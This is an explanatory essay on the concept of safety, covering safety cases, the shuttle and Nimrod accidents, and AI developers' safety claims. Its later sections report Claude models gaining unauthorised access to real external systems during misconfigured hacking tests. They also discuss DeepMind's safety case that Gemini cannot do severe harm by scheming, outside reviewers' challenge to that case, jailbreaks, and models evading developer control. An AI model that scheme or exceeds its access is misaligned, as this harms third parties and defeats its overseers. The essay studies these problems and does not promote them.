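Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a limit for military and other safety-critical AI, because AI fails differently from people and less predictably. For a taxi, the comparison with human drivers is hard to avoid, since a human would otherwise be driving. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes is therefore relevant to whether its risk is acceptable, but it isn't enough on its own to settle the question.

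### Whether uncertainty belongs in the definition

Engineers may estimate that two machines each have a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone per use, basing one estimate on decades of records and the other on a guess. If safety depends only on the likelihood and severity of harm, the machines are equally safe, but most people would choose the one with the records.

In *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006), Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson argued that a definition of safety should include the likelihood and severity of harm, and also how uncertain our estimates of them are. By this definition, low risk is not enough for safety, because the knowledge behind the estimate also has to be good.

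Terje Aven replied in *Safety Is the Antonym of Risk for Some Perspectives of Risk* (2009). He agreed that uncertainty matters but thought it already belonged in the concept of risk. He defined risk as the possible consequences together with our uncertainty about them, and treated probability as only one way of expressing that uncertainty. Under this definition, understanding a machine poorly makes it riskier, so "safe" can again mean "low risk".

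The two sides would give similar advice about the machines, so their disagreement is largely about where to put the word "uncertainty". The disagreement still matters for the standards, because Guide 51 and MIL-STD-882E define risk by probability and severity. An engineer who follows those definitions strictly could report a guess and a well-supported estimate as the same risk.

Averaging over the possibilities can always turn a guess about risk into a single probability, but that number describes the risk of one use of a machine, not the range of outcomes over many uses. Suppose machine A is known to cause an injury once in a million uses. Machine B has a 99% chance of being harmless and a 1% chance of injuring someone once in 10,000 uses, which also averages one in a million. Over a million uses, A will probably injure at most two people. B will probably injure nobody, but there is a 1%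 chance that it will injure about 100, far more than A plausibly could. Further testing could also be more useful for B, because a test could reveal which possibility is true.

Habli deals with uncertainty by separating the claim from the confidence in it. An engineer claims that the risk is acceptable, then states how confident she is, given the precautions, the assumptions and what is still unknown. This keeps the usual definition of safety but stops engineers from presenting a guess as knowledge.

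### Whole systems, and what goes right

The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators and the organisation around them. Dobbe's 2022 chapter applies her lessons to AI, the first being that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. Designers can then concentrate on states they can prevent, without first estimating how often the worst conditions will occur.

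Dobbe uses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal to show what an analysis of the software alone would miss. The authorities used a system that classified families by their risk of fraud, and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families. Many fell into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe argues that the designers should have considered what a false accusation does to a family, which would have shown them the need for safeguards such as a proper way to contest the decision. The same error in the software would have done much less damage if officials had checked it and families could have challenged it quickly.

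Following Leveson's view, Dobbe concludes that an AI model cannot be safe in isolation, and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. This is awkward because thousands of businesses may build on one model, and few of them could examine it as well as its developer can. Car makers face a similar problem with parts that suppliers sell to many customers. ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop such a part for an assumed use if the supplier states the assumptions and the car maker checks that they hold. An AI developer could do something similar by saying, for example, that the evidence for its model covers drafting letters to customers but not medical advice. This would be consistent with Leveson's view and would spare each business from evaluating the model from scratch.

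Erik Hollnagel has a different objection, which is that the usual definitions describe safety by what should be absent. He calls this approach "Safety-I" and contrasts it with "Safety-II", in which as many things as possible go right. When one operation in 10,000 fails, investigators usually study the failure and ignore the 9,999 successes. Hollnagel thinks they should study the successes too, because people keep systems working by constantly adjusting to small problems.

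This could be useful in the case of the online shop. Its 10,000 conversations may have ended without harm because an experienced employee noticed odd refund promises and quietly corrected them. Someone who looked only for accidents would find none and might recommend cutting her job, unless they also asked why the conversations went well and discovered that she was one of the main safeguards.

Leveson responded in *Safety III* (2020) that Hollnagel's "Safety-I" misrepresents engineers, who have long designed hazards out of systems before anything went wrong. Counting successes can also mislead, as it did with the shuttle's seals. Hollnagel's advice is valuable when it leads people to find out how a system avoids harm, which they cannot learn by counting successes.

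### How AI researchers changed the word

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from the definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk and ask how people who work on AI have moved away from it. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a more powerful child. People later extended the word to new kinds of cases, such as adults at work, and to milder ones, such as single or unintended acts.

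Fearnley and Habli find that "AI safety" has widened to include both new kinds of harm and milder harms. The new kinds are systemic injustice, such as discrimination by hiring software or damage to democracy, and existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could destroy humanity or permanently take away its control of its future. Britain's AI Safety Institute, for example, included biased outputs and influence on democracy among the properties relevant to safety. The milder harms are effects on mood and mental wellbeing that fall short of serious psychological injury. Fearnley and Habli attribute the change mainly to the technology, since older machines could not hold conversations with millions of people.

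Fearnley and Habli's evidence consists largely of statements by governments, researchers and campaigners. These show that influential people now use the word "safety" widely, but not how common each usage is. It is also debatable whether existential risk is a new kind of harm. Fearnley and Habli include it partly because it covers the loss of human freedom and purpose, but human extinction would also mean everyone's death, and death has always counted as a harm. Extinction differs from a boiler explosion in that nobody can estimate its likelihood from past cases.

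Other critics think the field has changed what it calls safe. Dobbe's 2025 paper examines the *International AI Safety Report*, the work of 96 experts, which defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". He objects that this treats safety as the reliability of a model. A face recognition system can be extremely accurate and still help a government persecute people. Dobbe acknowledges that the definition also mentions malicious use and costly failures in high-stakes settings, so it looks beyond the model to some extent. But it doesn't allow for an acceptable level of risk, so under a strict reading, a model that gave one harmful answer in a billion would not be safe.

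Khlaaf and West say that AI researchers confuse safety with "alignment" (whether a system pursues the goals people intend) and "capabilities" (what it can do). A system can do exactly what its owner wants and still be dangerous to everyone else. MIL-STD-882E has a similar problem because, except for environmental damage, it counts harm as a mishap only if it is unintentional. Under that definition, a missile killing its intended targets is not a mishap. Khlaaf and West want safety to include harm that follows from a system's purpose.

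Singhal argues that what AI companies call safety is closer to security. Engineers judge safety by the risk that society will tolerate from the whole system, while security depends on whether anyone or anything has broken the owner's rules. A gun locked in a box that only its owner can open is secure, but whether people are safe from it depends on the owner and on the laws and customs that govern owners. Similarly, a model can stay within every boundary its developer set while people use it to do serious harm.

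Singhal concedes that such boundaries can reduce real risk, for instance by keeping a model away from dangerous tools. They may be the most important precaution against some dangers. If a model could evade its developer's control, the developer could not count on correcting it or switching it off. Keeping the model under control would therefore protect people against many other failures, but it would not show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

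### Which harms should count

Suppose the shop's AI system gives vaguer answers to customers who write in poor English. Nobody is injured, but these customers miss refunds more often than others. An engineer who counts only damage to health, property and the environment as harm might class this as unfair service, while one who also counts discrimination would call it a safety problem. The shop should fix it either way, but the safety team may not look for it unless it is classed as a safety problem.

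The journalist Reed Albergotti, whom Fearnley and Habli quote, thinks the wide use of "safety" puts nearly every possible drawback of software into one category. He compares it to making OSHA, the agency in the benzene case, responsible for workplace discrimination and retaining workers who have been laid off. The philosopher John Tasioulas made a similar complaint about the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit, in which he found "pretty much all values under the sun". If safety covers everything people value, a claim that a system is safe is almost impossible to test.

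A vague category of safety can also help companies. Fearnley and Habli cite research on "safetywashing", in which developers present general improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety. If any better answer counts as a safer one, a company can describe all work that improves its model's answers as safety work.

In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise that adds psychological harm to the traditional list but leaves systemic harm to the wider field of AI ethics. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 offers a legal precedent by defining harm as "physical or psychological". The researchers also think existing methods could handle psychological harm. An engineer can list what might cause a chatbot to abuse a user, what the abuse might lead to, and which precautions would prevent it or limit the damage. Systemic harms are much harder to analyse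 this way, because they develop over years and depend on politics, culture and the economy.

One of their examples involves Dora, an automated assistant that telephones patients of Britain's National Health Service. If Dora handles the easy consultations, clinicians may see only difficult cases and burn out sooner. This would harm the clinicians psychologically, and exhausted clinicians make more mistakes with patients. Someone who tested only Dora's conversations would not find either harm.

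Fearnley and colleagues count even temporary frustration and sadness as psychological harm. They still require the risk of harm to be unacceptable before a system is unsafe, and a small chance of mild irritation would normally be acceptable. Measuring the risk is the harder problem. Fearnley and Habli cite a study in which users' mental state worsened in more than 34.4% of cases after conversations with character-based chatbots, but those users were simulated by software, so the study is weak evidence of how often real people come to harm.

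The line between psychological and systemic harm is also less firm than the compromise requires. The Dutch benefits scandal was a systemic injustice that caused debt and severe distress to identifiable families. Fearnley and colleagues note that safety engineers learned to assess environmental damage by working with outside specialists, and argue that they could learn to assess psychological harm the same way. A critic could use the same history to argue for including discrimination. A harm shouldn't be left out of the assessment just because it is hard to measure, though engineers shouldn't promise a precise estimate of its risk.

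Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the fullest case for the wider usage in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). They propose that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This defines a field of research, whereas Lowrance defined a state that a thing can be in, so one can accept both definitions. For example, a project to reduce bias may count as safety research without anyone claiming that the system is safe once the project ends.

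They reject two narrower views of the field. One limits it to catastrophes caused by future AI, which would exclude much of the work researchers already do on present systems. The other treats it as a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude, for example, philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power. They also argue that small and large harms often share a cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both. Researchers who study only one of these problems may miss a solution to the other.

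Their practical argument is that if the field covers every kind of harm, researchers can choose projects by how much harm each would prevent. Restricting the field to catastrophes or to engineering methods would exclude some good projects. Their definition would not require less work on catastrophes, which would still take priority if it did prevent the most harm. But the definition leaves out work on whether those who use AI have legitimate power, or on how AI could help people flourish, unless that work aims to reduce harm.

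This argument depends on people being able to compare very different projects fairly. A funder may find it much easier to measure a reduction in biased answers than in the chance of a disaster, and may favour the bias project for that reason. A specialised team might then prevent more harm than a broad one, even though it ignores some worthwhile projects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give good reasons for researchers to share findings and conferences and to take part in political debates together, but weaker reasons for a single team or budget to cover every harm.

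Safety claims can also be narrow, even though the research field is wide. Fearnley and Habli see one benefit in the growing list of harms, because developers now have to say which harms they mean. The shop could claim that its system has an acceptably low risk of giving dangerous advice about cleaning products, and separately assess how the system treats customers with poor English. A customer or regulator could then ask for the evidence behind each claim.

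## Showing that a system is safe before it is used

In industries where one failure can kill many people, companies usually have to show evidence of safety before they start operating. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for regulating high-risk AI, gives the example of nuclear power, where designers must show that they expect damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years. By the rule of three, showing this from operating records alone would require reactors of the same design to run for a combined 30,000 years without core damage, so the designers have to argue from what they know about the reactor.

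Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call this work "assurance". It should give people good reasons to believe that a system will cause certain harms very rarely or never. They think testing alone is enough only for everyday risks. For critical systems, engineers also need a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the precautions deal with them.

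### Working through one hazard

One hazard at the online shop is that its AI system might tell a customer to mix two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas when combined. After identifying this hazard, the shop's engineer estimates the risk. If, as before, one customer in 50,000 asks about such a mixture and the system gives a dangerous answer half the time, one conversation in 100,000 contains advice that could kill someone.

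To reduce the risk, she decides to add a filter, a simple program that looks for questions about chemicals and replaces the system's answer with the manufacturer's safety instructions. If the filter misses no more than one such question in 100, dangerous advice will reach at most one customer in 5 million, even if the system gets every missed question wrong. She can test the filter without waiting for customers to ask about chemicals. By the rule of three, 300 varied questions without a miss would support the 1% limit. To support the one-in-5-million figure directly, she would need 15 million ordinary conversations without dangerous advice.

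Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this approach for AI in general. They argue that nobody understands how an AI model works well enough to be confident that it won't fail, so engineers should surround it with simpler components that they do understand. This is harder when those components need AI themselves. For instance, a program that stops a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles first has to recognise them.

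Somebody then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the shop has 10,000 conversations a year, it can expect one dangerous answer in 500 years. A retailer with a million conversations a day could expect one every five days with the same filter, and would probably want another precaution.

Before release, the engineer should ask other people to look for flaws in her reasoning. A colleague might point out that customers misspell product names or describe a bottle by its colour. After release, staff need to keep checking what the filter misses, because the shop will sell new products and customers will ask new questions.

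### What goes into a safety case

A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by evidence", that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. It sets out the reasoning so that other people can examine it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites this widely used definition from a British defence standard.

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 fire at Windscale. Britain's offshore oil and gas industry followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and its railways after a fire at King's Cross station and a crash at Clapham. High-rise housing was the latest to adopt them, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Under this approach, a regulator sets the goal, and the company chooses how to meet it and justifies its choice. Habli and colleagues explain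 that companies know their own systems best, and that detailed rules can fall behind the technology.

A safety case has a claim, which is the statement the company wants others to accept, and a context, which describes the use and conditions the claim covers. It also has evidence, such as test results, calculations and operating records, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim.

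The shop might claim that its system poses an acceptably low risk to customers. The context would be that it answers questions in English about orders, returns and household goods, in up to 10,000 conversations a year, and that an employee approves every refund. The argument would divide the main claim into smaller ones that people can check separately. The shop's record of 10,000 conversations without recorded harm helps with some of these much more than others:

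| Smaller claim | Evidence the shop could provide | What the clean record adds |
|---|---|---|
| The shop has found the main hazards. | A list drawn up with staff, reports of trouble with similar systems, and an outsider's search for anything missing | Little, because a hazard may exist for years before it hurts anyone |
| Dangerous advice about cleaning products rarely reaches customers. | 300 varied test questions, all caught by the filter | Almost nothing, because there is an 82% chance that none of the 10,000 customers asked about a dangerous mixture |
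| The system rarely misstates the returns policy. | Test questions with known answers, and transcripts checked against the policy | A useful limit of about 3 in 10,000 if staff checked every transcript, but much less if they only waited for complaints |
| Staff would notice harm and act on it. | Trial complaints, and transcripts with planted mistakes to see how many the reviewers catch | Nothing by itself, because a broken complaints system also produces a clean record |
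| The next version will be as safe as this one. | An agreement that the supplier will announce updates, and a repeat of the tests after each one | Little, unless the shop can show that the versions behave alike |

The clean record is therefore most useful as evidence against common mistakes that somebody would have noticed. Whoever argues that the system is safe also has to explain why each test is relevant. If the person who wrote the filter also wrote the 300 questions, the questions may contain only the product names she had already thought of, and the result would be little evidence of how the filter works for real customers.

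### Challenger

Engineers who know how to argue that a system is safe before it is used can still end up relying on the fact that nothing has gone wrong as evidence of safety. This happened gradually at NASA over several years.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the stacked segments of each space shuttle booster rocket. The designers did not expect hot gas to reach the rings, but it burned one on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, reacted to such damage by increasing the amount they considered acceptable.

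By March 1984 Thiokol had calculated that the gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed, so NASA kept flying. By April 1985 Thiokol had lowered its worst-case prediction to 0.070 inches, but that month a ring lost 0.171 inches. In July, nobody told NASA's top-level review how far the loss had exceeded the prediction. NASA's booster manager put a formal restriction on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row.

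In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman objected to a calculation that officials used to justify the final launch. On an earlier flight, gas had burned into a ring to a depth of a third of its radius, and in a test the ring had failed only when cut to a depth of its full radius. Officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared it to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. The bridge is still standing, but its design has failed because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

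On 27 January 1986, the day before *Challenger*'s last launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the night would be unusually cold. They feared that cold, stiff O-rings would seal too slowly. On the coldest flight so far, with the rings at 53°F (12°C), a lot of soot had got past them, and the engineers recommended not launching below that temperature. Someone on a conference call pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, replied that much more soot had got past on the cold flight, but when asked for figures to support his concern, he had only those he had already presented.

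The managers saw no pattern in the temperatures of the flights with damage, but they should have included the flights without damage. The Commission counted damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. NASA could have learned that cold was dangerous if anyone had compared the undamaged flights with the damaged ones, instead of counting them as proof that the design worked.

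George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's staff left the call to discuss it privately. According to Boisjoly, a senior executive, Jerald Mason, then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol approved the launch. *Challenger* took off the next morning with a joint temperature of 31°F (−1°C). A booster joint failed, killing all seven people on board.

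Lund later told the Presidential Commission that before then his company had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. He said that on that evening "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that his company could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail. Boisjoly also testified that the usual burden of proof had been reversed.

No engineer could have met that burden. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals had worked on the fatal flight, so anyone who had "proved" that they would all fail would have been wrong. If engineers have to prove that a rocket will fail, managers can approve a launch with an unacceptable risk, such as a 10% or even a 50% chance of killing the crew.

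The Commission's own finding about a reversed burden of proof concerned ice on the launch pad, not the seals. Rockwell, which built the orbiter (the part of the shuttle that carried the crew), had told NASA it could not assure a safe flight. The Commission thought NASA seemed to expect Rockwell to show that launching was dangerous, when Rockwell should have had to show that it was safe. The Commission also found that Rockwell's advice had been ambiguous and that ice did not cause the accident. The evidence of a reversal over the seals is testimony from people who took part, and they did not all describe the pressure in the same way. Mason said NASA's comments had little effect on his thinking.

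### Columbia

*Challenger* was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight, and *Columbia* was lost on the 113th, in 2003. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the 87 missions between the two accidents passed without a major incident. That record was weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because even at the engineers' earlier estimate of one loss in 100 flights, there was a 42% chance of a run that long.

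Insulating foam that broke off the space shuttle's external fuel tank could endanger the crew, and NASA's design rules said that the tank must not shed such debris. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with available images. As shuttles kept landing safely, engineers and managers increasingly treated foam as a maintenance problem. The worst pieces came from a ramp near where the tank joined the orbiter. NASA missed two of the seven known losses from the left-hand ramp until the Board told it to re-examine its pictures.

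In October 2002 a large piece broke off this ramp and damaged one of the boosters. NASA had classified the earlier losses from the ramp that it knew about as anomalies, which meant that someone had to resolve each one or prove it harmless before the next launch. This time managers chose a lower classification and scheduled two more flights before the investigation was due to finish.

The second was *Columbia*'s last flight. About 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of foam hit its left wing. The engineers who assessed the strike wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers asked them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the pictures. The Board concluded that managers had again required engineers to prove that the situation was unsafe. But the engineers needed the pictures to find out whether the damage was dangerous. On 1 February hot gas entered the wing through the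 damaged area as *Columbia* returned to Earth, and the orbiter broke up, killing its crew of seven.

The engineers also made mistakes. They used a computer model designed for much smaller pieces of debris, and when it predicted possible penetration, they discounted the result based on their judgement and experience. Managers then heard that there was no threat to the flight and asked little about the assumptions behind that conclusion. Making managers prove that a flight is safe would not by itself have corrected a poor analysis, but it would have given them a reason to want the pictures, because they could not have proved safety without them.

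Feynman compared flying with damaged seals to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that the comparison makes sense only in hindsight, because a person playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may kill. NASA's staff assessed the seals and the foam one launch at a time, and each decision seemed reasonable to them. If so, urging people to be careful would do little, because they already thought they were being careful. NASA could have required them to stop and explain any damage the design did not allow for, even if the previous flight had ended safely.

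### Nimrod

A formal safety case does not always prevent this kind of reasoning. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel reached a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), who had led the official Nimrod Review, traced the deeper causes to design flaws from 30 years earlier. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the fire, had missed obvious risks.

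The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the 2009 Review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The Review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that the Review called the work "archaeological" because the people who compiled the safety case searched for old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, instead of looking for gaps in its safety.

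These people had the usual burden of showing that the Nimrod was safe, but they thought its flying record had already done so. Thirty years of flying is good evidence that an aircraft rarely catches fire, but much weaker evidence about a fire that requires fuel to leak in a particular place and reach a hot pipe, which may not happen for decades. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* notes several earlier incidents that should have served as a "wake up call".

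The Review called the Nimrod safety case a "lamentable job". It also concluded, in a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. The accident is therefore evidence against trusting a safety case merely because it exists, but not against using safety cases. However, it is easier to say that careful engineers would have found a hazard once investigators know where the fire started.

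### Criticisms of safety cases

Whoever writes a safety case usually wants the system to pass, so the method is prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's existing beliefs. An independent reviewer can help if they take part and have some power, but one who can be overruled by the manager whose schedule is at stake may not be much better than none. The Presidential Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference call before *Challenger*'s launch. Safety staff did attend the meetings about *Columbia*'s wing, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board described them as passive, and they depended on the programme they were supposed to supervise.

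Companies can also ask someone to make the strongest case that the system is unsafe. At the shop, this person might object that the engineer wrote both the filter and its test questions. The engineer could respond by testing the filter on questions from people who have never seen it. The burden of proof stays with the engineer if she has to answer any plausible objection before the shop can rely on the filter. If the critic instead has to prove that the filter will fail, the shop has reversed that burden, just as NASA did.

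It is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence of safety when a mistake could kill a crew than when it would send a parcel to the wrong address. Managers may reply that a worried engineer can always imagine another disaster, and that nothing would launch if every worry had to be resolved. During the *Challenger* call, the engineers proposed a specific temperature limit, based on the coldest flight so far, which would have delayed the launch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" His complaint would have been fair if the engineers had wanted certainty, but they had asked only for that limit.

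A safety case can also turn into paperwork. Habli and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and say that a safety case should be a continuing way of thinking about safety as well as a document. NASA's reviews before *Challenger*'s last flight produced several inches of paper that didn't mention the trouble with the O-rings. One way to tell whether a safety case is more than paperwork is to ask what changed because of it. If the shop set its launch date before commissioning the safety case, and no finding could have delayed the launch, the case probably did little to protect customers.

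There is also little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, even though the method requires companies to support their own claims with evidence. Habli and colleagues report that critics have found no robust evidence that safety cases are effective as a form of regulation, and that industries adopt them because they seem sensible. Such evidence would be hard to get, because industries have often introduced safety cases after a disaster, when companies were likely to be changing many other things. Safety cases do let outsiders see which assumptions a company relies on, but this is a weaker benefit than a demonstrated reduction in deaths.

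Finally, no list of hazards is ever known to be complete. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that complex systems often fail because parts that each work correctly interact in ways nobody expected. Better methods can find more hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite researchers who applied Nancy Leveson's method of analysis to two AI systems, one that monitored prescription drugs and one that recognised faces for the police and courts, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. These findings are encouraging evidence for the method, but they also suggest that other systems in use have hazards nobody has listed.

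Some precautions work even when nobody has foreseen the cause of a failure. If the shop caps the refund its system can promise, this limits the loss whether the system misread a policy or was tricked by a customer. The shop should also update its safety case after release, whenever a complaint or a near miss reveals something new.

Updating a safety claim helps only if evidence against the claim can overturn it. After flights, NASA's engineers examined the damage to the seals and the foam strikes, and came to consider each new kind of damage normal. The Board compared their experience to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to fit larger and larger departures from the design. The shop could guard against this by deciding beforehand what would make it withdraw the system, such as a single case of dangerous advice reaching a customer.

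Even a company that updates its safety case honestly cannot rely on learning from failures if the first one would be catastrophic. Bloomfield and Rushby make this point about systems whose failure would be irreversible or have grave consequences for society. Nearly all the evidence that such a system is safe has to be available before anyone uses it. This makes it especially hard to write a safety case for a powerful AI model, because even its developers do not understand in detail how it works.

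## What AI developers' safety claims rest on

Companies that build the most capable AI models usually publish a "system card" with each one, a long document describing how they tested the model and what they found. Some also publish risk reports, in which they argue that the remaining danger is acceptably low. Developers make five main kinds of claim in these documents, listed here roughly from the one that commits them to least to the one that commits them to most:

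| What the developer claims | Who has the burden of proof | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| "We found no sign of the danger." | In practice, critics who think the danger is there | Proof that the developer did find a sign. The danger itself could turn up later without making the claim false. |
| "The model adds little to existing dangers." | The developer, for the comparison with existing tools | Evidence that people can do much more harm with the model than without it |
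| "We cannot rule the danger out, so we added safeguards." | The developer, who has to show that the safeguards work | A dependable way around the safeguards |
| "The model cannot do it." | The developer | One demonstration that it can |
| "Here is our full argument that the risk is acceptably low." | The developer, at every step | The failure of any step that the conclusion depends on |

A developer that claims more about safety gives critics more to check, but it does not necessarily have better evidence. One system card often contains several of these claims about different dangers.

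### "No indication"

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, has two examples of the most cautious claim. Anthropic saw "no indication" that the model could develop new offensive hacking capabilities, and had not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Yet Opus 5.5 matched or beat two of the company's other strong models on every hacking test in the document. To judge the first statement, a reader would need to know how likely the tests behind it were to detect this ability if the model had it.

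Anthropic's search for its own past accidents shows that the number a developer finds depends on which records it searches. In some hacking tests built by an outside partner, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic reported three such incidents on 30 July 2026, after an AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August, while assembling files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them.

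Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding the four again is some evidence that the search worked, but staff knew about them when they designed it, so the result is weaker evidence that it would catch unfamiliar kinds of incident. Claude was also reviewing the work of other Claude models, and might overlook behaviour that it does not recognise as wrong.

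### Little added risk

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to what existing tools already make possible. OpenAI relied on this concept in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone could download and modify. Before the release, OpenAI trained the larger model to be as dangerous as the company could make it in biology and hacking, to imitate what a malicious user might do. OpenAI reported in the model card that even this version did not reach its threshold for high risk. On most of the biology tests, open models from other developers already came close to matching it.

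This argument is sensible if a malicious person could download one of those other models instead. But the other models may themselves be dangerous, so a new model that is no worse than them may be dangerous too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often compare an AI system with existing systems that nobody ever formally certified.

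Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If each of ten successive models makes an attack 10% more likely than the one before, the last makes it about 2.6 times as likely as it was at the start. Waymo avoids this problem by comparing its cars with human drivers, a baseline that does not change when Waymo updates its software. AI developers could similarly compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as what a novice can do with a search engine.

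### Safeguards against a danger nobody can rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft of the model and against its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had done for earlier models. OpenAI did something similar that July with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks. It said in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it switched on the safeguards meant for models with that capability.

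Unlike NASA's managers before *Challenger*'s last flight, the company in both cases responded to missing evidence without waiting for somebody to prove the danger.

The evidence that safeguards work can be weaker than the policy suggests. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, which Anthropic said allow it to offer Fable to everyone. Someone who got past them would have something close to Mythos, which Anthropic reserves for organisations it has vetted. The public evidence for the previous version, Fable 5.1, included another "no sign" claim, that Anthropic had not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. How reassuring this is depends on how skilled the attackers were and how long they tried.

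Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5.1's safeguards would keep blocking some harmless requests, and said it was working to reduce these errors. Customer complaints about refusals give a company a commercial reason to relax its safeguards, so evidence that they worked at launch may soon be outdated.

### "The model cannot do it"

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, includes a claim of inability, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic held this view "with some uncertainty", and judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon of this kind. When it released Opus 5.5 three weeks later, Anthropic said that several of the weaknesses it had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1 had not improved.

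A model's recorded failures in tests are better evidence of safety than an absence of reported harm, because testers gave the model a hard task and saw it fail. But the model might have succeeded with better instructions or tools.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, argued in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by "scheming", or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It argued that to do severe harm, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what it is and of its circumstances. It also argued that tests showed the model lacked at least one of these abilities. If both claims are right, nobody has to work out what the model's goals are, which is a much harder problem.

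### What outside reviewers made of DeepMind's case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) describes what six outside reviewers found after spending about four person-months examining this safety case. To counter the confirmation bias of those who wrote the case, the reviewers set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear argument, but found problems in both halves of it.

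DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need comparable stealth to do it. The reviewers responded with two accidents that required no stealth because ordinary checks failed. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

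Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage was well above it, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. A saboteur could submit the same faulty updates, and the people checking them would have no more reason to stop them. So both cases are relevant to DeepMind's argument about deliberate harm, even though they were honest mistakes.

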